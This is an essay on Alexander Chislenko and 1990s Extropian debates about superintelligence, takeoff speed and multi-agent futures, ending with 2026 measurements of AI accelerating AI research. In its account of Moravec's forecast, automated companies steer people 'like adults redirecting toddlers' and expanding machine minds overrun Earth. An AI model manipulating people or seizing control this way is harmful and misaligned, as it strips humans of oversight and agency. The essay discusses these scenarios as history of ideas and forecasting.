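# Alexander Chislenko's Place Among the Early Transhumanist Writers on Superintelligence

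## Who was Alexander Chislenko, and what did he think technology was doing to people?

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko (1959–2000) was a Russian-born software designer and essayist who wrote in the 1990s about how people merge with their tools and what sort of intelligence might result. He left Leningrad for Boston in 1989, according to the transhumanism wiki on Fandom, which takes the date from his home page. His technical speciality was collaborative filtering, in which software collects people's ratings of books, films or messages and recommends to each person what others with similar ratings liked.

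The method can go badly wrong when the data are thin. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) recalls ordering a "Bananas in Pyjamas" video for his small daughter and getting a recommendation for "Texas Chainsaw Massacre II", presumably because one earlier customer had bought both. Goertzel worked alongside Chislenko and thought his designs were far more sophisticated, "probably the most advanced in the world". Goertzel was a friend and offers no measurements, but he reports that Chislenko led a team that built some of these designs at Firefly, a company that Microsoft later bought. Chislenko (1996) signed *WWW/FWD*, a post to an Internet discussion list, with a Firefly address. He also did research in the Society of Mind Group at MIT. He put his essays online for anyone to read, and hoped for what he called a hypereconomy, in which people would earn money for ideas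 that others found useful.

### The Extropians

Most of Chislenko's readers were Extropians. They were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to carry intelligent life beyond its human form and limits. When someone on the movement's e-mail list asked for a definition, Chislenko left it to his friends and gave only a hint. His reply, *Re: question on transhumans*, compares the transhumanist to a new breed of Renaissance person. The movement grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow started in the late summer of 1988 with fifty copies. The e-mail list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994.

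The Observer (1995), the British Sunday newspaper, found some Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City and described "a loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Goertzel goes further, saying that the vast majority wanted to abolish government, or nearly all of it. Chislenko agreed with them, and Goertzel traces Chislenko's conviction to his years under Soviet rule. Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) is a fair sample of the magazine. Its first two dozen pages include the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in Cyberspace", Hal Finney on electronic cash and More on transforming oneself by technology.

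Chislenko did some of the organising as well as the writing. On behalf of an "Extropian Action Team", he asked the cypherpunks, a neighbouring mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, which weekend would suit them for an event. In April 1998 he took over the magazine, which by then existed only on the Web. More (1998), in *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*, called him "my first choice" and cited his intellectual accomplishments and long familiarity with the subjects.

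Three terms from these circles recur in this report. A superintelligence is an intellect of any kind that far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The singularity, in Vernor Vinge's sense, is the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which progress becomes much harder for humans to understand. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach the singularity.

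Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Max More hoped that individuals would remake themselves with technology and become more benevolent as a result. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to leave people behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest of them, proposed to write a "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code to become more and more intelligent.

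The Extropians did not agree about any of this. Their third conference, EXTRO 3, held in 1997, included a panel titled "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", and More (1997), in *EXTRO 3*, announced that Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, would chair it. Darren Reynolds (1997), who was in the audience, reported to the list in *EXTRO-3* that Minsky argued the singularity would come once a machine could design a better machine faster than people could. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. Chislenko had his own doubts about any single breaking point, based on a theory he presented at the same conference.

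### Why tools change faster than organs

Later reference works have muddled the dates of his two main essays. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of the movement's writing, place the EXTRO 3 talk in 1999, and the Fandom wiki dates the written version to 18 July 1999. But Chislenko (1997), in *EXTRO-3*, his own e-mailed announcement, gives the conference as 9 and 10 August 1997 in San Jose, with himself among the speakers, and Reynolds wrote up the talk on the night of the 10th. The published text bears the year 1997 and still has the speaker pointing to "my notes for this speech". (The 1999 date may belong to some later web copy.)

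The other essay, "Intelligent Information Filters and Enhanced Reality", is a year older. More and Vita-More credit their reprint to *Extropy* 16, from 1996, but their list of contributors dates the essay to 1997. The date is almost certainly 1996, because Chislenko mentions the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in February 1996, as a recent event.

Chislenko (1997), in *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, begins with competition between systems of any kind. A system does better in present conditions if it can perform more functions, which he calls complexity, and if its parts work closely together, which he calls integration. To grow, it also needs what he calls liquidity, by which he means two things. The first is a structure's independence from the matter that carries it, as when a pressure wave crosses a material that stays in place, or an animal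 passes its features on to a separate body. The second is the freedom of a system's parts to change and combine in new ways, which requires modular designs and common interfaces. Growth depends on this freedom, because copying alone only produces more of the same.

Firmly joined parts can form a complex, well-integrated unit, but they are hard to rearrange. Chislenko regards the living organism as a compromise between integration and flexibility. The parts of a body are physically connected, but bodies are temporary, and ecologies and societies consist of many separate bodies that communicate, so the larger system can keep changing its shape.

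If a body grew every tool it could use, Chislenko argues, its owner would have to carry them all everywhere, even when a task called for only one. The body would also evolve more slowly. The more functions it has, the less each one affects whether it survives, so natural selection acts more weakly on a mutation that improves just one. If survival depended equally on a hundred organs, improving one would matter roughly a hundredth as much as it would in a creature that had only that organ. Detachable tools avoid this problem. People can try a new spade and throw it away without risking a whole organism, and spades can improve while spears stay the same. On this account, humans are a generic core that takes on attachments, some for an hour and others permanently, through learning. Chislenko calls such a creature a "dividual".

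Chislenko overstates the importance of detachability, though. Tools also change fast because people design them on purpose and copy each other's improvements, which works just as well for things that can't be detached. A surgical technique can change within a decade, even though it is in the surgeon's head and hands. Chislenko's definition of technology partly addresses this objection, since it covers anything intentionally designed, including languages and skills. By that definition, it doesn't matter whether a technology is inside or outside the body, and he remarks that he identifies more with his writings than with the bacteria in his stomach.

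Chislenko suggested the term "functional cyborg", or "fyborg", for a biological being with technological extensions outside the body. The Fandom wiki gives contact lenses and mobile phones as examples. A cyborg, by contrast, physically combines flesh and machinery, which is hard to do because the human body has no clean internal interfaces for engineers to use. The body's outer surfaces are much easier to work with, so people have always extended themselves from the outside, and Chislenko expected them to continue doing so for a while.

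Chislenko called a thermometer a "functional implant" because, although it hangs on the wall, it does an internal job by telling people their own temperature. He put a lecturer's notes in the same category. Clothes were a "wrapper", because they come between the body and nearly all its contact with the weather, and cooking was a wrapper for the stomach. The picture that accompanied the talk showed a cyborg, a fyborg, a robot and a natural human, but he added that the human only looked natural from outside, since her head was full of concepts that other people had made.

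### From roads to meanings

Chislenko saw tools taking over more decisions in every kind of extension. A mousetrap already acts alone, on logic its owner has delegated to it, and he considered a software agent the same thing in a more liquid form. But he gave most of his attention to transport, because it determines how far apart the parts of a system can be and still function as one. He thought systems with good enough connections might eventually replace the body as the main carrier of intelligence.

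His sequence begins with physical transport. He liked to imagine a city without traffic lights, where cars cross junctions at 100 miles per hour and pay each other in digital cash for slowing down. He also expected that, perhaps within five to ten years, small flying robots would deliver objects, watch distant places, carry drugs and kill people anonymously. Reynolds took from the talk a warning about "flying assassin automatons". Drones now do all of these things, though mostly later than he expected.

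Once goods can go almost anywhere, somebody has to know which goods to send where, so the second stage is the transport of signals, which carry information about what is available. Slow communication had kept economies and cultures within geographic limits, and he predicted that fast communication would therefore end territorial sovereignty, the nation state, and wars over territory between advanced economies. Fast communication has had much less effect than he expected. Nation states still exist, and Russia has been fighting for Ukrainian land since 2022.

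Signals then pile up too. Nobody can attend to all of them, each person understands only a few fields, and specialists in different fields use different words for similar things. Chislenko borrowed a term from biology, "reproductive isolation", for ideas that never come into contact. The third stage, semantic transport, would be a system with enough information about the meaning of its contents to send them to anyone who could use them, including people who had not known what to ask for. Search engines and collaborative filters were early examples, so his day job and his theory were the same project. Both appear in the title of his essay "Automated Collaborative Filtering and Semantic Transports", which is listed in *Information Management*, an undated page of links for transhumanists.

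People have a small role in this system. They judge what an object means and what it is worth, and machines organise the flow of knowledge from there. Chislenko calls people in this role "semantic sensors". Early tools were small and specialised, and humans decided how everything fitted together. He believed that this relation was reversing, with humans specialising in making particular things and assessing their quality while the machine economy provided the general structure. In his view, each human was becoming "a specialized tool in the automated distributed system".

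Chislenko offers little evidence for such a large claim, and the best of it concerns bandwidth. People can take in only so much sound and video. He expected home connections to reach that limit in a decade or two, after which any further growth in traffic would be between machines. But that growth would not by itself put machines in charge. A bank's directors can still close it, even though its computers exchange far more messages than they do.

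Chislenko had been blunter in the earlier essay, from 1996, about whether people could still redirect the whole system. He expected them to enjoy growing benefits from a system whose inner workings they understood less and less. They would go on guiding events "for a while", but later their part in evolution would be "of little interest to anybody except humans themselves". Even the job of semantic sensor was temporary, since he thought the handling of meaning would move out of biological brains just as storage and calculation had. None of this seems to have troubled him much. In *MEDIA*, a post from his time as editor, he observes that humans had been much better at bringing such developments about than at understanding what they were doing, and wonders whether some public cluelessness might even be good for progress.

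### Glasses that edit the world

Chislenko used a pair of glasses to show what daily life inside such a system might be like. The idea had started with e-mail. He wanted to give writers more freedom and readers better software, instead of adopting the standards people on the Internet kept proposing to make everyone's language clearer or less offensive. A program on the reader's side could change spelling, dates or units, or blot out obscenities. Even the simple conversions are harder than they look, because a program that turns feet into metres has to leave "a duck with two feet" alone. He proposed that messages store their meaning explicitly, recording which words are measurements and how exact they are, so that each reader's software could display them in the form the reader preferred.

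Chislenko then applied the same filter to sight and called the result Enhanced Reality. A device captures the scene, alters it and shows the result to the wearer in real time. It might only magnify the scene, or shift frequencies so that X-rays become visible. It might turn noise into fog, so that the wearer sees the noise instead of hearing it. It could also mark a radioactive box with a skull and crossbones, put a red aura around an angry man, or remove every advertisement from the street.

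In one of his examples, a person with a reputation for lying appears with a long nose. The glasses can't detect a reputation by sight, so they need another source of information. Chislenko says that such filters could use the wearer's stated preferences "or advice from your peers". Using peers' advice is collaborative filtering again, applied to neighbours instead of films. If a whole community used the same settings, the long nose would become part of a common world that people could point at and talk about.

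Some of these aids would be imperceptible. The glasses might brighten an object just long enough for the wearer to notice it, but too briefly for the brightening itself to be noticed. The wearer would spot their own name in a page of text without realizing the glasses had helped. Chislenko liked this because the aid would feel like a natural ability. It would also let whoever had set the filter steer the wearer's attention without the wearer knowing.

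He saw that control was the difficulty, and asked who should have the right to decide how a person perceives things. He questioned whether you may make your neighbours look like pigs or see them naked, and whether they may insist that your glasses erase them from view. Parents might want filters for their children, who might prefer an "obscenity-enhancement filter". He imagined libertarians campaigning for "freedom of impression" while governments settled on an "approved perception of reality". He also partly developed a technical answer. If everybody came to depend on the filters, the software could hide a person's body and possessions from unauthorised observers as a standard feature, making the person in effect invisible.

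That protects the person who is looked at, but not the wearer. Readers often told Chislenko that people would abuse the technology to force perceptions on others. He agreed that safeguards were "more than important", but joked that any adequate scheme would make the essay too long for his contemporaries to take the time to read. This is a poor answer, because by his own account people readily give up the truth about how things work for a convenient interface. That would give the owner of the filter enormous power over them, and Chislenko doesn't say who the owner would be. His one practical rule is that the more control you want over your surroundings, the more careful you should be in choosing filters, so it would be a mistake, for example, to see every traffic light in your favourite colour.

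### Fluid identity

The glasses also blur the line between a person and the person's equipment, and Chislenko extended this point to the idea of a self. In the past, he says, four things coincided: what was attached to your bones, what belonged to you, what you could feel and what you could control. Technology separates them. People control machines that they neither own nor touch, and somebody else might one day own part of your body or your intelligence. This creates problems for law, which depends on the four coinciding. If a criminal makes many copies of himself and then alters himself beyond recognition, it is unclear whom the court should punish. It is also unclear what a courthouse guard should take away from a visitor who can turn any part of his body into a camera or a weapon.

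Identity need not disappear if the four criteria for it, which used to agree, no longer do. People can still settle on one of them, as courts do now when they treat a company as the same company after all its staff have changed. Chislenko considered whether an outside observer might follow a being's sequence of goals, which he called a "teleological thread", and count that as its identity. But goals change several times in an ordinary human life, and he expected them to change faster in more advanced beings. Every so often such a being would go through a "death forward", a change so thorough that it lost its identity in any reasonable sense. Although the transhumanist movement was devoted to life extension, he supposed that most progress-minded individuals would have short identities and might not care about prolonging the life of the bodies that carried them.

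Chislenko called the beings of the far future "infomorphs", a word he borrowed from the writer Charles Platt for intelligences made of information and tied to no particular body. He thought even this word was too definite, because it implies that something keeps a functional identity. Identities might eventually dissolve altogether and leave a mix of "a superliquid economy, cyberspace anarchy and distributed Artificial Intelligence". He admitted that this might look like "crazy functional soup" to people today.

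## Did Chislenko expect a singularity?

Chislenko's far future sounds at least as strange as Vinge's, but he didn't think any single moment would separate it from the present. He gave his reasons in a debate that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson complains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. I. J. Good, Minsky, Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but sent nothing. Thirteen people commented, including Chislenko, More, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians' e-mail list.

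### Vinge's claim

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might take the form of a computer, a network and its users, a person closely linked to a machine, or a biologically improved human.

Vinge expected rapid change once superhuman intelligence existed, and he argued for this by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection does, because each change has to be tested in the world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate "what if" questions in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals, and they could work on designing still better minds. The old rules might then stop applying "in the blink of an eye".

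Vinge thought that faster thinking would not be enough by itself. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and thought the important changes would come from qualitatively better minds. He also wrote that if people could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, hardware progress would level off and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

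By the time of the debate, Vinge had reduced the claim to two points. In *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, he says that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand. The change might be sudden (a "hard takeoff") or gradual (a "soft takeoff"). He would still have bet on a very hard takeoff, in a system made of many small distributed parts. He thought the next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

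Hanson was exasperated because he had wanted a specific thesis to attack. He concluded that "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Chislenko expected a singularity in that broad sense, but he objected to the idea of a sudden break.

### Chislenko's doubts

Chislenko told Hanson that his favourite signs of progress had changed several times in 25 years, and that he "no longer" believed in a single event after which development would speed up without limit or break unpredictably. This position, called gradualism, holds that the change to superhuman intelligence may be fast but has no single breaking point.

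His first reason was the record of earlier forecasts. People had projected the growth of population until it slowed, then energy consumption until that slowed, then expansion into space, and had now moved on to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought the pattern natural, because a quantity attracts most attention just before it peaks, when it is growing most impressively. All of history then looks like a preparation for that one explosion, and everybody forgets having been equally excited about something else. He did not accept that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, was a law at all. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he went on doubling his height every five years. (A child one metre tall would pass five metres in under twelve years.)

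This is a good warning about method, but it can't show that computing will peak too early to matter. A trend may stop only after the world has passed some threshold. Chislenko himself remarked that certain problems need a certain amount of a resource "and then they are just solved", and building a mind might be one of them.

Vinge made nearly the same point in his reply. He agreed that people focus on whatever is growing fastest, and added that engineers do it too, using their big gains in logic hardware to make up for poor progress in things like batteries. But he thought computing power objectively deserved special attention because, unlike population and energy, it was plausibly connected with the creation of superhuman minds. If superhuman minds never came, Vinge expected people to find other enthusiasms while technology continued along narrower paths.

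Chislenko's comment already answered this. Suppose engineers can model a small insect's intelligence today, and in forty years have a million times the memory and a million times the speed (roughly what doubling every two years would give). "All we'll get", he wrote, "is a lot of very fast insects". Vinge made the same point with his example of a dog. They disagreed about how soon someone would find better designs, and Chislenko feared that truly intelligent software might hold up everything else.

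He also expected progress to change in character along the way. Until then, extra computing had brought large gains because it made up for old human weaknesses, such as slow arithmetic, and opened up resources that had accumulated in nature over a very long time. Once artificial systems exceeded the biological world in size and complexity, civilisation would have to rely on engineering itself, and nobody could assume the old growth curves would still apply.

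Chislenko thought the other part of Vinge's claim, that the future becomes unknowable, depended on the observer. To make a prediction, an observer must choose which quantities to follow. Population and oil prices are easy to follow but are no longer good indicators of where civilisation is going, and nobody has a good model of the quantities that are. So for most people, he wrote, the singularity "has already arrived". They can't follow the world now, and one with more and smarter machines would be about as confusing to them. He preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which people can approach from many directions and which recedes as they move. Large research organisations might understand the whole system better than anyone had before, even while unaided individuals fell behind.

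Others on the list also liked the word "horizon", and Vinge explained there why he did not. He conceded that someone who became more than human along the way would see only a horizon. But he expected a change as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he thought "horizon" implied that the same person arrives on the other side. An embryo becomes a child, he said, but it would be odd to say that the embryo's view had widened. That objection has little force against Chislenko, who had already given up the idea of a lasting identity and advised people to think of themselves as processes. The size of the change is a better objection. People baffled by the modern economy can still vote, sue or ask an expert, and all of these depend on other humans who understand enough to help. If no human understood enough to help, people would be much worse off than they are today, even if they felt no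 more confused.

### Can improvement feed on itself?

Max More accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that a rapid rise in intelligence would follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. A fast artificial researcher would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

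Chislenko concluded that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought superintelligence would change the world gradually even if it arrived suddenly, because it would need money, partners and physical equipment, and would have to work mostly at the pace of the organisations around it. His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before computers made them more productive, because firms first had to reorganise their work.

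Hanson objected that improvement itself gets harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study add less and less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains shrink over time. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had also become harder to design. Still, Hanson told the list that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their current rate, the economy might double every two years, though he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

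Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a machine takes one month to improve its own ability by 1%, and each gain lets it work 1% faster. If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third takes 1/1.01² of a month, and so on. The times add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, so an endless series of improvements would take less than eight and a half years. If each improvement is instead 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every improvement takes a month.

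| How much harder each task is than the last | How long each step takes | What happens to ability |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | About 1% less each time | Endless gains within 101 months |
| 0.5% harder | About 0.5% less each time | Endless gains within 202 months |
| 1% harder | Always one month | Doubles about every 70 months |
| 2% harder | About 1% more each time | Rises in roughly a straight line |

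Nothing physical improves endlessly, and Vinge said plainly that he did not expect anything to become infinite. But to rule out an explosion, Hanson has to show more than that improvements get harder. If each task is 0.5% harder than the last, there is still an explosion, only later. Difficulty has to grow at least as fast as ability to prevent one. Hanson's examples suggest that it often has, but they all come from a world in which human brains did most of the work of making improvements and stayed the same themselves.

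Yudkowsky thought this was about to change. In his comment for Hanson, he wrote that a seed AI might begin far below human level and complete its rise in "a fraction of a second". He responded to More in a longer essay, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which calls More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised and treats it as a question about feedback. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. The process sustains itself if each gain leads to an equal or larger one, but the program gets stuck if the gains shrink.

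Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck early, before it understood its own design, and then pass human level in "a sharp snap upwards". He argued that a program combining human understanding with a machine's speed and accuracy would be a much better programmer than the people who wrote it. He admitted that More could be right, because humans all have roughly similar intelligence, which might mark a natural barrier. But he didn't think human brains were a fair test, since people can't rewrite their own neurons.

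The argument gives a condition for a sudden takeoff, but Yudkowsky had no measurements to show that any program would meet it. He thought the result would be good, though he wrote that he couldn't be sure, and he later gave up this view. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is right and more likely to act on it. He noted that this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that otherwise he "could be suicidally wrong".

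### Machines that design machines

Chislenko believed that better design methods would have to come from "slow humans" or from automatic evolution, in which programs vary at random and the best survive. He thought evolution was promising but limited, because spacecraft take too long to test over many generations and nobody wants to develop control software for a nuclear power plant by trial and error.

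Chislenko left out machines that design other machines. The omission is surprising because Good had described such machines in 1965 and Minsky had brought them up at EXTRO 3, where Chislenko also spoke. Damien Sullivan, another of Hanson's commentators, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, although he saw no reason this should lead to an explosion.

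The gap matters much more now. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the share Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic got the estimate by having its own models rate it. Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with that of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chislenko's premise is therefore false, and without it the fast insects are no longer a reason to expect slow progress.

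The speedup in research is harder to estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

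Cotra's estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) illustrate Hanson's point. Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Models improve through both larger training runs and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, these must advance two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, keeping up the new pace also takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the pace of progress today takes ten times as much research labour.

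A doubled pace could still be the beginning of an explosion. In the example where tasks get no harder, the machine's pace doubles after about 50 months, again 25 months later, and again about 13 months after that. In an explosion, therefore, the pace would double at shorter and shorter intervals. METR has found one doubling, which might equally be a single jump of the kind Hanson described. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time.

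The measurements are also uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress remained linear on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

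Chislenko's gradualism has held up better than his argument for it. Claude's share of the work rose very quickly, but over months, and nobody could name the day the world changed. Chislenko himself had predicted periods of accelerating growth that unaided humans could not keep up with. But an intelligence explosion would probably look much the same in its early stages.

### Who gains from a sudden break

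Chislenko had seen the Soviet system break down, and the experience had put him off such upheavals. In February 1998, about six months before Hanson's debate, he wrote to the list about this "mini-singularity". By his account, many people had worked and sacrificed to bring the system to its breaking point, but the existing power structures, "both official and shadow", seized the opportunities. Party officials, the military, industry and the mafia were already in the best position to use the turmoil. They threw off the restraints of the old laws and legally acquired enormous wealth, while the population lost its savings and its small social guarantees. Minor officials and grocery store managers also did well. The dissidents got no reward or even thanks, and by 1998 most were trying to earn a salary by serving the new elite.

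Chislenko called his emigration "a little personal singularity". It had been difficult and lonely, but he would not have traded it for the position of any of his former peers. Emigrating left him with "less motivation to expend my effort for common Singularity".

This is an argument against working for a sudden break, but it gives no reason to think that one won't happen. If anything, the Soviet collapse shows that a large system can fail faster than most people inside it expect. The collapse is a useful guide to who would benefit as long as humans control the new machines, because those who already have money, computers and political connections would again be in the best position. It is less useful for the singularity Vinge had in mind, which might bring in minds that had not existed before, because the winners in Chislenko's story had all held some power under the old system.

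## Would superintelligence be one agent or many?

Chislenko expected advanced intelligence to consist of many specialised parts in shifting combinations, with no single mind in charge, and he doubted that the new minds would be individuals. Chislenko (1997) gave economic reasons for this view in *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"*, the year before Hanson's debate.

Chislenko first objects to calling a system an ecology because it consists of living things, or a society because it consists of humans, since neither label describes much about how the system works. He would rather sort systems by how their parts are joined and controlled. By this standard, a communist economy resembles a single organism, because its parts act on orders from the centre. An economy of contracts resembles a forest, except that agreements, rather than niches, hold its members in place.

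A system of computer programs would differ from all of these in two ways. First, skills would be easier to copy. A human translator can translate an article far more easily than she can teach somebody else to translate, but copying a translation program often takes fewer resources than running it. Second, distance would hardly matter, just as it hardly matters to callers when phoning anybody in the country takes the same effort. No location would bring a higher rent, and there would be no remote valley where a separate species or dialect could develop.

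Chislenko imagined future intelligence as "a collection of highly specialized tools" with very fast connections, because programs, unlike animals, can borrow the parts they need. What looked like a personality would be a limited contract between parts that plan, perceive and act, and each part could work under many other contracts at the same time. For instance, a research project might combine a planner, a translator and a program that runs laboratory equipment. To an outsider, the three would look like one scientist. This apparent scientist would cease to exist when the project ended, but the translator would still be in use on many other projects.

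### What a price leaves out

All these parts need some way to find each other and decide what each is worth. Ordinary prices do some of this by letting selfish, short-sighted buyers and sellers adjust to what everybody else needs without understanding the whole. But a price is an average, and people still find out whether a product suits them in particular much as they did before money existed, by trying it or asking around. Chislenko wanted a "second signalling mechanism" to carry that information, and he called an economy with such a mechanism a hypereconomy.

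Suppose a used van costs $9,000. Ana wants it for delivering flowers in town and Ben wants it for camping in the mountains. The price is the same for both. In a hypereconomy they could also see estimates like these (the numbers are invented):

| Who makes the estimate | Worth to Ana, for flower deliveries | Worth to Ben, for mountain trips |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic's program | $12,000 | $5,000 |
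| Earlier buyers with similar needs | $11,000 | $8,500 |

Ana should buy the van and Ben should not. Ben can also see from the gap between his two estimates that his case is uncertain, so he might pay for another opinion. Chislenko's formula for each entry is the "value of this object for a purpose P as estimated by an agent A". According to Goertzel, Chislenko thought that programs could pay other programs for advice about where to get advice, and that a shopping agent might buy futures and options on lettuce as well as the lettuce.

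Chislenko thought this kind of market was a more modest idea than the "psychohistory" of Isaac Asimov's novels, which predicts the future of whole societies. He only wanted it to provide better information for each decision as it came up. But he hoped it might eventually grow into a mixture of economy, community and distributed artificial intelligence, with an "emerging self-awareness."

Agent A is the weak point because Ana can't check the mechanic's program, and the van's seller would pay for a higher estimate. Competition between estimators would help if buyers could tell afterwards which ones had been right. That is easy with vans but much harder with insurance plans or diets, which Chislenko also listed as uses.

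### A market or a Borg

In his 1998 comment for Hanson, Chislenko described the world he wanted as "a free-market Society of Mind". "Society of Mind" comes from Minsky, who held that a mind consists of many small agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Chislenko added a market, in which agents with diverse goals would coordinate without coercion, under "sophisticated balancing mechanisms and safeguards". He feared that the world would get a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg" instead. The Borg in *Star Trek* are a collective that absorbs people and leaves them no will of their own.

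Chislenko did not expect the good version to arrive by itself, so he asked for research on contracts, game theory and secure communication. He wanted it soon, because the tools of the 1990s would influence whatever came later. In his own project, "meta-agents" would coordinate the others and settle who owned which knowledge, again without coercion. It is hard to see how this would work. If two agents claim the same idea and the loser ignores the decision, somebody has to cut the loser off or let the decision lapse. Ordinary markets rely on courts backed by police. Chislenko asked for safeguards but didn't describe any that would enforce such decisions.

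His own premises also point towards the Borg. If distance protects nobody from competition, the second-best translation program must compete directly with the best one. If copying is nearly free, the best one can do every translation in the world. Such a market might contain millions of agents but only a few designs. Specialisation would preserve some variety, since a translation program can't run a laboratory, but only until somebody builds a program that does both jobs well.

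### Moravec's successors

Moravec also expected a large population of artificial minds, and he worked out in more detail what would happen to people among them. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he predicted four generations of robots, the last of which, between 2030 and 2040, would reason as well as humans. He thought humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

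In Moravec's scenario, people would retire in comfort while fully automated companies did the work. Human voters would tax the companies to pay everybody a pension, eventually from birth. The companies would have the law built into their software and would be "happy to die" sooner than break it. Anti-trust rules would split up any company that grew too big, and "police" clauses would oblige the others to suppress an outlaw, by force if necessary. Moravec did see one weakness in the scheme, which was that companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

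The laws would also not bind the companies and former humans that leave Earth, which Moravec (1995) calls Exes in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*. Exes trade, merge and form joint ventures, and they mostly keep their word, because a reputation for cheating would do lasting harm among immortals with perfect memories. But an Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Over time the Exes convert the matter around them into computers, and the boundaries between minds become fluid, much as Chislenko expected. Their expansion finally reaches Earth, where the robots guarding the planet can't stop it. Humans may continue as simulations inside much larger minds.

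None of this troubled Moravec. The Futurist (1999) quotes him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds" that would share human goals and values. In a 1995 interview with Charles Platt that Elon University summarises, he remarked that progress "is inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is. Yet in his forecast humans lose the planet despite competition, contracts, reputations and anti-trust law, which weakens the hope that having many superintelligent agents would keep people safe.

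### Do evolutionary stages fight to the death?

Chislenko was more reassuring. According to a quotation on the Fandom wiki, he held that "representatives of consecutive evolutionary stages are rarely in mortal conflict". His examples were that multicellular organisms did not drive out single-celled ones, animals have not exterminated plants, and cars have not eliminated pedestrians. He thought that each stage cooperates with the previous one where their interests meet and otherwise ignores it, and that most of the pressure on any creature comes from its own peers. The wiki gives no source or date for the passage, so it is unclear when he wrote it or whether he had Moravec in mind.

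The microbe example is sound. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* also notes that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after plants and animals evolved, and that some found new homes in animals' guts. The physicist Michael Nielsen made a similar comparison in Hanson's debate, arguing that superintelligent machines might want a niche that people hardly use. Vinge liked the comparison but worried about "second and third rate superhumans" who would stay behind in the human niche.

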